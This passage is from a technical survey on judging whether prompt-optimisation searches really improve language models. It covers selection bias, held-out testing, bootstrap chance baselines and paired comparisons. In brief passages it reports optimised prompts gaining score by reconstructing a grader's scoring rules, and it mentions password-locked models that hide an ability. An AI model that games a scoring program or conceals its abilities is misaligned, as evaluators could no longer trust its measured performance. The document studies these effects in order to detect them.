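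Some evidence supports more elaborate search. In *SEPO* (2026), scores on a subset of the tasks fell by 4.7 points when the program could no longer follow several lines of search. Agrawal and colleagues' tests of the Pareto set in GEPA also favoured keeping a varied pool of prompts. Both results concern keeping more than one promising prompt, which an evaluator can approximate by restarting a simple search from different prompts.

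### Do similar prompts get similar scores?

A search that makes small edits works best when similar prompts get similar scores, because a good prompt is then likely to have other good ones nearby. If the scores of similar prompts are unrelated, earlier results are little help in choosing what to try next, and the search does little better than picking prompts at random. Researchers call the pattern of scores across all possible prompts a "landscape", which is smooth in the first case and rugged in the second.

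Zhu and colleagues measured the landscapes of their three tasks using between 58 and 96 prompts from their searches. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and measured the distance between every pair of prompts. For pairs that were about a distance d apart, they calculated

γ(d) = 1/(2N) · Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

where N is the number of such pairs and aᵢ and aⱼ are the accuracies of the two prompts in a pair. This is half the average squared difference in accuracy. It is small if prompts at that distance score alike, and levels off once the distance is so great that their scores are unrelated.

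They then fitted a curve to these values. According to the curve, the correlation between two prompts' scores falls with distance as

ρ(d) = exp(−d / r)

where r, the "range", is larger for a smoother landscape. It came to 0.17 for the financial formulas, 0.18 for AppWorld and 0.66 for the financial labels. Two prompts 0.3 apart would therefore have a correlation of about 0.18 on the formulas and 0.64 on the labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the labelling task is smooth because a rule that helps the model tell one group of labels apart often helps with other groups too.

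Different searches came first on the formulas and on AppWorld, even though the two landscapes were about equally rugged and a rugged landscape ought to favour methods that explore more widely. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the type of error. On the formulas, one mistake in reasoning led to others, so SAGE's detailed analysis helped, while the errors on AppWorld were mostly procedural and easier to fix. This explanation is plausible, but the winning margins were so small that the difference in winners may be due to chance.

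The measurements also cover only prompts that were good enough to survive a search, so we can learn little from them about the landscape around a bad starting prompt. They may miss changes in formatting as well. The separator between worked examples hardly affects the meaning of a prompt, but Su and colleagues found that it can change accuracy greatly.

*Diverse Prompts* (2025) found that two simple features of a prompt, its length and its number of worked examples, correlated only weakly with accuracy. Longer prompts did slightly worse on some tasks and slightly better on others.

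Prasad and colleagues found a more useful predictor of how much a search improves scores, and it takes only one round of search to measure. They measured how widely the scores of the first few candidates varied on each task and compared this with the gain from the full search. The correlation across the eight tasks was 0.94 for GPT-2 XL and 0.75 for babbage. For curie, the largest model, the correlation was 0.51 and not statistically significant. If the first edits barely change the score, more edits of the same kind may not help either.

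### Results on current models

Prasad and colleagues also found that better models gained less. When the search started from a description of the task, GrIPS added 9.4 points for GPT-2 XL, 4.3 for babbage and 2.4 for curie. They suggested that models with a better understanding of instructions might need less prompt optimisation.

Many older tests now leave little room for improvement. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses searches on five models, including GPT-5.2. The models' average accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith was already 97% before optimisation, so no prompt could raise it by more than about 3 points. In 2022, text-davinci-002 scored 10% on GSM8K and 18% on MultiArith with a plain prompt.

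In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four types of optimiser on Qwen3.8 Flash, a reasoning model. One changed separate parts of the prompt, such as the role and the output format, and another did the same but favoured changes suited to a profile of the model. The third was GEPA. The fourth, ESPO, grouped rewritten prompts by strategy and resampled their scores to choose between them. None gave a statistically significant gain. On a financial analysis task, for example, GEPA improved the score by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1.

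Some searches made the prompt much worse. When Yang and Li began by changing the prompt according to rules based on the model's profile, three runs on the financial task ended with scores of 0.13 or 0.14, compared with 0.67 for the unchanged prompt. Searches that began with the unchanged prompt always stayed close to its score.

They also tried two harder tests. On 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond, the most difficult part of the GPQA science test, the methods scored between 85% and 87%, about the same as the starting prompt. GEPA rejected every new prompt in 28 rounds. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, each method answered only two or three of 30 questions correctly. GEPA had added specialist advice to its prompts, such as conventions for writing chemical structures as text, but this did not help on new questions. A further round with 100 questions showed no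 significant difference between GEPA and the starting prompt.

These results do not rule out moderate gains. Yang and Li's default setup used five examples to develop prompts, eight to choose between them and 20 for the final test, so each test answer changed accuracy by 5 percentage points. A difference of two or three correct answers out of 30 is too small to distinguish a useful prompt from a useless one. The GPQA result is stronger, but a score of 87% there still has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

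### The gain on GPT-6

Yang and Li found one large gain, on the financial task, where GEPA raised GPT-6's score from 0.7039 to 0.8914. ESPO found nothing better than the starting prompt on that task. Yang and Li give GEPA's gain as 0.14, but those scores differ by 0.19. In a second test, the same prompt scored 0.8441, which would give a gain of 0.14.

The new prompt contained some of the scoring rules, which GEPA had worked out from feedback on failed answers. When Yang and Li removed that section, the score fell from 0.8441 to 0.8092. They therefore attribute 0.035 of the gain to gaming the scoring program and the remaining 0.105 to better instructions. But the two tests of the complete prompt differ by 0.047, more than the effect of removing the section, so the 20 test examples are too few to divide the gain this precisely. Even without the scoring rules, the prompt scored about 0.1 higher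 than the starting prompt, so some of the improvement is probably real, though this result comes from only one search.

### Three kinds of headroom

Yang and Li use "headroom" for the gap between a model's current score and a perfect one, and divide it by cause:

- **Knowledge:** the model lacks a fact or skill that the task needs. They place their GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam results here and recommend a better model, or giving the model access to documents, instead of a better prompt.
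- **Output length:** the model doesn't have enough space to finish its answer. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15 and none of the methods could raise it.
- **Format:** the model has the right answer but misreads the instructions or presents the answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. They expect prompt optimisation to help only with this kind.

This checklist is useful before starting a search, but its categories are harder to separate than they look. A failed search is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge, since the candidates may not have included the right prompt. The list also has no clear place for a model that could solve a problem by reasoning but answers at once. "Let's think step by step" changed far more than the format of text-davinci-002's answers, though it gave the model no new facts about arithmetic.

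*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) describes a similar case. The model had to answer questions that required combining several pieces of information, and the prompt required it to output only a JSON object, a standard data format. With up to 1,024 tokens per answer, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 19% to 62% with GEPA, 64% with MIPROv2 and 55% with TextGrad. The optimised prompts often made the model write out its reasoning before the JSON, which broke the format instruction. This reasoning probably caused much of the gain, though the experiment did not test its effect separately.

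Output length still affected the scores. When replies were limited to 200 tokens, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 47% of the replies to MIPROv2's prompt, and the prompt scored only 41%. A search can therefore find a prompt that brings out a much better answer but scores poorly because the reply is cut off. An evaluator should raise the token limit before concluding that a prompt has failed.

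### Chess and agent tasks

Current models can also fail to improve when their starting scores are low. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six optimisers on eight models with 559 chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. Every search began with one plain sentence asking for the best move, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the new prompts for the methods that needed an optimiser model. Four models improved significantly. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-4o Mini did not, although their starting scores were only between 6% and 32%.

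GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark already wrote long answers, averaging about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens, so a prompt that asked them to reason would have added little. That can't explain the results for the other two models, which answered in about 12 tokens. They may lack the necessary chess skill, or the searches may have missed a prompt that would have helped. Lesort and colleagues used each optimiser's recommended settings and didn't give them all the same budget, so their results can't show which algorithm is most efficient.

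Gains can still be large on agent tasks, where a model has to carry out a series of actions. In the AppWorld results from Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 64% of the tasks before optimisation and between 78% and 80% after it. The model has to find out how the simulated apps work, write code that uses them and deal with the results. A prompt can explain procedures that the model would otherwise have to discover by trial and error, so it can raise the score even if the model already reasons well. Some of the gain then comes from information in the prompt.

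## Telling a real gain from a lucky one

A prompt search will usually appear to succeed even if none of its prompts is better than the starting prompt. Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which tasks are in the score set and, for many models, on randomness in generating the answers. The search keeps the prompt with the highest score, which is more likely than the others to have been lucky, so its score is too high on average. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the "winner's curse".

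### The best of fifty equal prompts

Suppose a search produces fifty candidates, each of which would solve 60% of tasks in the long run. The evaluator scores each one on 100 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. A single candidate is about as likely to score too low as too high. But the highest of fifty draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the centre. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of them is expected to show

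60 + 2.25 × 4.9 = 71%

An evaluator who reports this score has found an eleven-point gain that does not exist.

With 20 tasks, the standard error is 11 points and the best of the fifty is expected to score about 83%. With 500 candidates, the most that the example settings for *Plum* allow, the best would be expected to score about 90% on 20 tasks. Halving the bias takes four times as many tasks.

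As a rough guide, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias for k candidates as the standard error times √(2 ln k). This estimate is too high. For fifty candidates, it gives 2.80 standard errors instead of 2.25.

Luck can also make the search choose the wrong prompt. If one of the fifty candidates has a true accuracy of 65%, the rest are at 60%, and each is scored on 100 tasks, the better prompt gets the highest score only about one time in eight.

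### Scoring every prompt on the same tasks

These figures assume that the errors in the candidates' scores are independent, as if each candidate had its own 100 tasks. Most searches use the same tasks for every candidate, which reduces the problem. If the tasks happen to be easy, all the candidates score too high together, and none gains an advantage. Their ranking depends only on the tasks that some prompts solve and others fail.

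Two unrelated prompts with 60% accuracy would disagree on about 48 of 100 tasks. Rewordings of the same instruction usually disagree on far fewer. If every pair disagreed on only 12, the correlation between their results would be 0.75, and the selection bias would shrink by a factor of √(1 − 0.75), or one half. The best of fifty would then score about 65.5% on average instead of 71%. If all fifty solved the same tasks, they would tie and there would be no selection bias.

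Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, give the general formula. When two prompts run on the same n tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2γ) / n

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of each prompt's results from task to task and γ is their covariance, which is positive if the prompts tend to solve the same tasks. In the example with 12 disagreements, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points. With separate tasks for each prompt it would be 6.9.

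Testing every prompt on the same tasks makes the comparison between them fairer, but if the tasks are easy, the winning prompt's accuracy will still look too high. The evaluator should therefore measure the gain by subtracting the starting prompt's score on those tasks from the winner's.

### How much of the gain survives on new tasks

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this bias in SPLICE. The program returns the prompt that scores highest on the examples used for selection, which makes its score there too high on average. They therefore report results from a separate test set.

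*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compares 17 optimised prompts with their starting prompts. The average gain was 7.9 points on the examples used during the search and 5.2 points, about two-thirds as much, on new ones. Of the 12 prompts that had improved during the search, three did worse than the starting prompt on new examples, each by only one answer.

Giummarra and colleagues checked whether an evaluator could have predicted which gains would last. They ran two optimisers on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a reasoning model. One was GEPA, and the other was SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice placed before the task. For each search they simulated how large a gain the best candidate would show if none were truly better, then compared this with the real gain. The figures are in points:

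| Search | Gain on the score set | Typical gain from chance | Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Chance could easily explain every gain but one, and only that one lasted. Both searches on MATH-500 gained six points, but GEPA's gain was much stronger evidence of a real improvement because it came from the best of three candidates on 100 tasks, while SkillOpt's came from the best of 20 on 50.

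SkillOpt's loss on HotpotQA came from an edit that was harmful, not merely ineffective. The edit, the only one SkillOpt accepted, instructed the model to include qualifying phrases in its answers, and the scoring program penalises long answers. SkillOpt accepted it because the score set was noisy.

Even a large gain during the search may not carry over to new tasks. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated the SkillOpt search on HotpotQA with Qwen3.8 27B, the score rose by 15.6 points during the search but fell by 3.2 points on held-out tasks. The starting score during the search was 62%, while the plain prompt scored 82% on the held-out tasks. Luck in the choice of 100 tasks can't explain that gap alone, so the two measurements probably differed in some other way as well.

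### The gain that chance alone would produce

The most detailed study of this problem is *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026). It uses three classification tasks, each divided into groups. The CivilComments task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, with eight groups based on the identities that comments mention. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, in ten genres. The third task is to detect toxic comments in six languages.

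For each task they collected the final prompts from several optimisers, including GEPA, APE and EvoPrompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the prompts, and the target was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. They added eleven versions of the starting prompt that differed only in the line telling the model how strict to be when unsure. They scored each prompt by its balanced accuracy in the group where it did worst, because developers often want a prompt that works acceptably for everyone.

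To find out what luck alone would give, they used a paired bootstrap, which imitates new test sets by redrawing examples from the existing one:

```
repeat 4,000 times:
    draw a new test set from the real one, with replacement
    for each prompt:
        gain = score(prompt) - score(starting prompt), on the new set
        centred gain = gain - the same prompt's gain on the real set
    record the largest centred gain
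chance baseline = average of the recorded gains
noise ceiling   = value that 95% of them do not exceed
p-value         = share of them at least as large as the real best gain
```

Each redrawn set has the same number of examples from each group, and for each correct answer, as the real set. Some examples appear more than once and others not at all, so the scores vary roughly as they would across fresh samples.

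Subtracting each prompt's gain on the real test set from its gain on a redrawn one removes any true improvement. This leaves only the variation that comes from the choice of examples, as if no prompt were better than the starting prompt. Suppose two prompts gained 1.9 and 0.5 points on the real test set, and 3.0 and 2.4 on a redrawn one. Their centred gains are 1.1 and 1.9. The program records the larger value, 1.9, because the search also picks the prompt with the largest gain.

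All the prompts use the same redrawn set, so the scores of similar prompts rise and fall together in the simulation as they do in reality. The baseline therefore accounts for the fact that 36 near-copies have fewer chances of a lucky score than 36 unrelated prompts.

| Task | Prompts compared | Best gain | Chance baseline | Noise ceiling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
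| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than we would expect from chance alone. Only the gain on MultiNLI was clearly larger than chance would explain.

With a noise ceiling of 5.0, this test could also have missed a true gain of three or four points on CivilComments. Marchenko and Somov therefore looked at balanced accuracy on the whole test set, which is less noisy. The best gain was 0.7 points, below the chance baseline of 0.8, and five prompts were significantly worse than the starting prompt. The prompts had changed the model's behaviour considerably, but mostly by trading missed toxic comments for false alarms.

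### How the score itself can mislead

Scoring each prompt by its worst group adds a second selection to the choice of the best prompt. Each group contains only part of the test set, so its score is noisier. Across the three tasks, the chance baseline for the worst group was about three times the baseline for the whole test set. When Marchenko and Somov split the MultiNLI examples into ten random groups, the number of optimised prompts with a significant gain fell from 17 of 22 to none, although the model's answers were the same.

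The worst-group score can also hide an improvement. One GEPA prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst language, so the reported gain in the worst-group score was only 2.4 points and not significant.

### Gains that did not carry over to other models

Four optimised prompts significantly improved the group that had been worst under the starting prompt. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on two other models of similar accuracy. These are the changes in points, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

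| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o Mini | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, first run, Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, second run, Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, language-magazine articles in MultiNLI | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA, language-magazine articles in MultiNLI | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

None of the gains on Gemma held on either of the other two models. If the gains had been only luck, they should have shrunk towards zero there, but three of the eight results were significant losses. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the searches had fitted the prompts to Gemma's pattern of errors.

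This does not make the gains false for Gemma, and it may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what Gemma can do. But it does make one model's best prompt a poor choice for comparing several models. The result comes from four prompts and two yes-or-no tasks, and other prompts have transferred well. For example, prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Which of the seven checks apply to any search

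Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks. Four of them concern groups: comparing the real groups with random ones, checking whether the same group stays worst when examples are redrawn, varying the number of groups, and following the group that was worst at the start. An evaluator needs these four only if the score depends on the worst of several categories.

Two checks apply to every prompt search. First, the evaluator should report the number of prompts compared and the chance baseline next to the best gain, which needs no new model calls if the answers have been saved. Second, the evaluator should run the winning prompt on another model to test whether the gain is a property of the task or of one model. Marchenko and Somov spent less than $2.50 per task on this second check.

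The remaining check compares the chosen score with simpler measures, such as plain accuracy and accuracy on each possible answer. This helps in any classification task because it exposes prompts that only make the model answer "yes" more often.

Expert judgement is a weak substitute for such checks. Before their follow-up studies, Marchenko and Somov wrote down 18 predictions about the results. Five were right, nine were wrong and four were partly right.

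### Three sets of examples

The main remedy for selection bias is to measure the winning prompt on tasks that had no part in choosing it. If an optimiser model writes the prompts, the evaluator needs three separate sets of tasks, for feedback, scoring and the final test. A prompt can score highly on the feedback set because it contains answers copied from that set. The scoring set is free of copied answers, but the search picks the prompt that does best on it, so the winner's score there is inflated too. Only the held-out test set gives an unbiased result. Giummarra and colleagues used 150 tasks for feedback, up to 100 for scoring, and 250 or 500 for the final test. Pan and colleagues measured the AQuA gain in *Plum* on training questions, so it lacks the protection of a held-out test.

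Marchenko and Somov show how much it matters to measure a prompt on different examples from those used to choose it. They checked whether the optimisers in the 12 searches on toxic comments had discarded better prompts than the ones they returned. The best discarded prompt appeared to be 2.1 points better than the returned prompt on average when it was chosen and measured on the same examples, but 0.1 points worse when it was chosen on one half of the examples and measured on the other.

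A held-out set stays unbiased only if the evaluator doesn't use its results to change the search. An evaluator who sees a disappointing score, changes the search and tests again on the same tasks is using the held-out set as another score set.

### Task-by-task comparison with the starting prompt

The evaluator should also run the starting prompt on the held-out tasks and compare the two prompts task by task. In the study by Giummarra and colleagues, Qwen3.8 27B attempted 250 problems from MATH-500 with each prompt:

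| | Starting prompt correct | Starting prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GEPA's prompt correct** | 204 | 22 |
| **GEPA's prompt wrong** | 3 | 21 |

The two prompts gave the same result on 225 problems, so the gain comes from the other 25, and is (22 − 3) / 250, or 7.6 points. If the prompts were equally good, each of those 25 problems would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split as uneven as 22 to 3 would be very rare. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the gain is 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 if each prompt had run on its own 250 problems.

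The same calculation can stop an evaluator from trusting a weak result. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an optimised prompt for checking clinical notes gained 5.2 points on the data used to choose it. That gain came from eight wins and three losses, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. The researchers had decided to keep a new prompt only if it beat the old one on held-out data. This one did not, so they kept the old one.

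### Repeated runs

A held-out test measures one prompt from one search. Another search with different random choices might have found a much better or worse one. Liu and colleagues ran their optimiser, BudgetAPO, three times on each task. With Qwen3.5 27B, it scored 1.2 points higher than the best rival. Its average varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a single run could easily have reversed the order.

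The model's answers can also vary when the prompt and tasks stay the same. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the original prompt's score on the same examples ranged from 0.531 to 0.649 across repeated runs, a larger difference than the gain claimed for the search.

To compare search methods, the evaluator should report the average and spread of results across runs, because reporting only the best run would bring back selection bias. An evaluator who wants the best available prompt can still choose one from the runs, as long as they choose it using the score set and run the held-out test only on that prompt.

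### Spending model calls where they separate candidates

Using more scoring examples makes each comparison more reliable but leaves fewer model calls for testing new prompts. When many candidates tie, the search chooses almost at random. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports runs with 16 scoring examples in which six to nine candidates tied for first place, and the optimiser MIPROv2 kept the first of them.

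One answer is to stop testing candidates that are clearly behind. This is known as racing, and CAPO is an optimiser that does it. TRIPLE treats the choice as "best-arm identification", a problem named after slot machines, in which a player has a fixed number of pulls to find the machine that pays best. A simple version of the idea halves the field in each round:

| Round | Candidates left | New tasks for each | Model calls |
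|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 80 | 960 |
| 4 | 6 | 160 | 960 |
| 5 | 3 | 320 | 960 |

This takes 4,880 calls, slightly fewer than testing all fifty candidates on 100 tasks each. The last three candidates have each run on 620 tasks, so the standard error of their accuracy is about 2 points instead of 4.9. But the early rounds are noisy. If one candidate has a true accuracy of 65% and the rest are at 60%, it has about a one-in-three chance of being eliminated in the first round. The method also needs 620 labelled tasks, which someone evaluating an unusual capability may not have.

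BudgetAPO decides how many examples to use before the search begins. It runs the starting prompt on 16 tasks and measures σ, the standard deviation of the scores from task to task. It then sets the number of scoring examples to

n = (σ / 0.10)²

so that a prompt's score has a standard error of about 10 points, with a minimum of 10 examples and a maximum of 30. On a set of graduate-level questions σ was 0.48, which gives 23 examples. On a test of following several instructions at once, σ was 0.23. The formula gives 5, so BudgetAPO used the minimum of 10. With 250 calls and two candidates per round, 10 examples allow 11 rounds and 25 allow only four. Every candidate runs on the same examples.

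With this budget, BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% across five models and seven tasks, and OPRO, the best of the five methods it was compared with, averaged 61.5%. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs, largely because its first pass through the score set could use up all the calls. Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on one of the models. Using a fixed 20 examples instead of the adaptive number lowered the score by 1.8 points, and drawing new examples each round lowered it by 1.4 points.

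Most of both effects came from HotpotQA, where BudgetAPO used the minimum of 10 examples in all three runs. The adaptive rule made each score less precise there, so it seems to have helped by allowing more rounds. A standard error of 10 points may be good enough to guide a search, but it is far too large for a reported result. None of these methods removes selection bias from the winning prompt's score, so the evaluator still needs a held-out test.

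### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a standard way to report results after a search. Their protocol, SIREN, estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing a prompt and then using it would work on new tasks. It starts when the search has finished:

1. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of prompts and sets aside a pool of tasks that the search did not use.
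2. A program splits the pool at random into two halves and scores every prompt on both.
3. The scores on the first half give each prompt a weight, with higher weights for better prompts.
4. The program applies these weights to the scores on the second half and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.

Each split therefore uses different tasks to choose a prompt and to measure it, but over the ten splits every task can be used for both. This makes better use of a small pool than a single split would. A bootstrap then gives a margin of error that accounts for luck in both the choice of prompt and the final score.

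Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on eleven open models with questions in mathematics and law. The winner's score on the full pool was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and optimiser. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

That comparison makes SIREN look better than it is, because the reference value uses SIREN's own way of weighting prompts. The weight of a prompt with score s is proportional to exp(s / τ), with s between 0 and 1 and τ set to 1. If two prompts score 60% and 70%, their weights are 47.5% and 52.5%. The weighted average is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, which is lower than the best prompt's score. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

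An evaluator measuring a capability usually wants to know how well the best prompt works. Setting τ to 0.02 would give the 70% prompt more than 99% of the weight, but it would also make the margin of error less reliable when several prompts are nearly tied. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the program always picked the top prompt, compared with at least 93.7% for the smoother weights.

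SIREN's margin of error also covers only the frozen shortlist, not the luck involved in producing it, so an evaluator who wants to know how much another search might have found still has to run one.

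## What a successful prompt shows about the model

A gain that persists on held-out tasks can have several causes. The prompt may have fixed a problem with the format or the instructions, brought out an ability the model already had, supplied information the model lacked, or steered the model towards whatever the scoring program rewards. One prompt can do several of these at once. The cause matters because a model that only needed a reminder about the answer format could already do the task, while a model that needed a list of facts may fail for a user who doesn't have those facts.

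### Format and instruction problems

Some of the best evidence on why prompts succeed comes from instructions that people wrote, which affect a model in the same way as a prompt found by search. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests coding agents (models that edit files and run programs) with and without "skills", folders of instructions for a type of task. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) audits this benchmark and examines some of the largest gains from skills.

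One task asked for a spreadsheet with formulas. A spreadsheet file normally stores each formula with its last calculated result, but a file written by a Python program may contain only the formulas. The scoring program read only the stored results. Zhang and Long gave it two versions of the same workbook, with identical formulas in all 143 cells that had them. The version with stored results passed all six tests, and the version without them passed three. The skill for this task told agents to calculate the results before saving, and the average score was 9% without the skill and 80% with it. Other advice in the skill may also have helped, but an agent could fail this test even with correct formulas.

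An evaluator can detect such a gain by regrading the saved answers from both prompts, for example by hand or with a program that accepts more formats. If the starting prompt's score rises almost to the new prompt's score, the new prompt mostly fixed the format. Regrading needs no new calls to the target model.

Regrading does not help when unclear instructions made the model do a different task. In another SkillsBench task, agents had to count flood days, but the instructions did not define a flood. The skill supplied the official flood threshold and the rule that a day counts if its highest water level reaches it, and scores rose from 1.5% to 70%. In such cases, the evaluator should add the missing definition to the starting prompt and measure the gain again.

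### Abilities the model already had

"Let's think step by step" is still the clearest example of a prompt that brings out an existing ability, because it contains no facts about arithmetic. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* looks for similar effects in 2,095 prompt revisions made by an optimiser. GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity and how much it encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning. On tasks with a sequence of steps, such as joining the last letters of several words, revisions that added self-monitoring gained about 6 points more than other revisions. Revisions that added redundant or irrelevant material gained 6 points less.

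Only those two of the 60 comparisons remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The optimiser also changed several features at once, so the study can't show that self-monitoring caused the gain. On mathematics, the estimated effect of self-monitoring was slightly negative.

To test whether the model already had an ability, the evaluator can cut the prompt down to its general advice and run it on new tasks of the same kind with different details. If the search used word problems about shopping, for example, the test could use problems about travel. If the shortened prompt still improves performance, the method for solving the problems probably came from the model.

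Researchers can check this reasoning on password-locked models, like those in *The elicitation game*. These models show a particular ability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers already know that the ability exists, so if a general prompt recovers it without the password, the prompt did not teach the model that ability.

### Information the model lacked

Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Elicitation*, deliberately searched for prompts that supply facts. They used the large model DeepSeek-V3 to identify missing knowledge from the target model's mistakes and add it to the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of medical codes rose from 28.3% to 51.7%, compared with 30.0% using OPRO, which searches for better instructions. One of the added facts was that the ending "0Z" in a procedure code means that the surgeon left no device in the patient. An instruction to analyse the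 code carefully would not supply that fact to a model that had never learned it.

The test was small. The published percentages are consistent with 60 questions, which would make the gain 14 answers and OPRO's gain one. But Llama also reached 46.7% both when it could search the web and when it received similar training examples with each question. All three ways of supplying information helped, which supports the view that the model lacked information.

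The most direct test is to remove the facts from the prompt and measure the score again. The evaluator can also ask the model for each fact without the prompt. If the model correctly explains "0Z", it already had the fact, and the prompt may only have triggered its use.

Another test is to give the same prompt to a weaker model. If the weaker model improves almost to the target model's level, the prompt probably supplies most of what the task requires. If the weaker model does not improve, the target model may be contributing an ability of its own, but this is weaker evidence because many prompts fail to help other models for unrelated reasons.

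The evaluator can also have the target model write its own instructions. In *SkillsBench*, skills written by people raised scores by 18 to 25 points on three combinations of model and agent software. When the agents wrote their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. The people had therefore contributed something that the models didn't produce for themselves, which may have been knowledge or only better judgement about what to write down.

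Removing one part at a time can give misleading results when the parts depend on each other. In this invented example, a prompt contains a method and a list of facts:

| Prompt contains | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Only the method | 60% |
| Only the facts | 60% |
| Both | 80% |

Removing either part lowers the score by 20 points. These two drops add up to 40, although the two parts together raise the score by only 30. Adding either part alone raises it by 10. The evaluator should report all four scores (with neither part, with each part alone, and with both) instead of assigning each part a share of the gain.

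### Fitting the scoring program

A prompt can also raise the score by matching a convention in the scoring program that has little to do with the ability under test. A third SkillsBench task was to find the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate. The scoring program accepted only answers within 0.01 km of a reference value calculated with a particular map projection. The skill specified that projection, but the task didn't.

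Zhang and Long calculated the distance in three ways. All three gave the same earthquake, but the distance was 3,553 km along the surface of a sphere, 3,878 km with the reference projection and 4,153 km with another common projection. The scoring program accepted only the second, so an agent that used the standard formula for distances on a globe would have scored zero. Average scores were 4% without the skill and 71% with it. Zhang and Long do not suggest that anyone wrote the skill to match the scoring program.

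The earthquake, flood and spreadsheet tasks made up 4% of the comparisons but contributed 17% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points, so most of the benefit of skills comes from the other tasks.

The evaluator can find this problem by scoring both prompts with a second program that checks the same ability differently and was not used in the search. The evaluator can also remove any text that describes how answers are scored, as Yang and Li did with the GPT-6 prompt that partly reconstructed a scoring rubric. Reading the scoring code is a useful start but can produce false alarms. Zhang and Long suspected another spreadsheet task because its scoring program also read stored results, but found that the program recalculated the formulas first.

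### How much the labels can add to a prompt

A search that edits prompts at random has few ways to turn the correct answers (labels) into new content. The limit derived here is a new, unpublished calculation, but it uses a standard method of counting the ways a search could have gone.

Hill climbing makes m candidates in each round and then either accepts one of them or keeps the current prompt. There are m + 1 possible outcomes. If the program makes its edits without looking at the labels, those outcomes are the only way the labels can affect the final prompt. Over T rounds, the information they pass into it is therefore at most

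T × log₂(m + 1) bits

where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With 10 candidates and 50 rounds, the limit is 50 × 3.46, or 173 bits. That would be enough to specify about eleven tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000.

The true amount is often much smaller. Twenty yes-or-no labels contain at most 20 bits, so a search that uses only those labels can't pass on more than that. If hill climbing accepts only five edits in 50 rounds, there are at most 2.1 × 10¹¹ possible histories, so the history contains at most about 38 bits.

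Other searches have different limits. Harmony search keeps the best ten of up to twenty prompts in each round. There are at most 184,756 ways to choose those ten, so each round can pass on at most 17.5 bits of information. An optimiser model that reads the labelled examples can copy answers into the prompt, as GEPA did with three training questions. In that case, the only general limits are the information in the examples and the length of the prompt.

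| Search over 50 rounds | Most information the labels can pass to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Hill climbing or annealing, 10 random edits per round | 173 bits |
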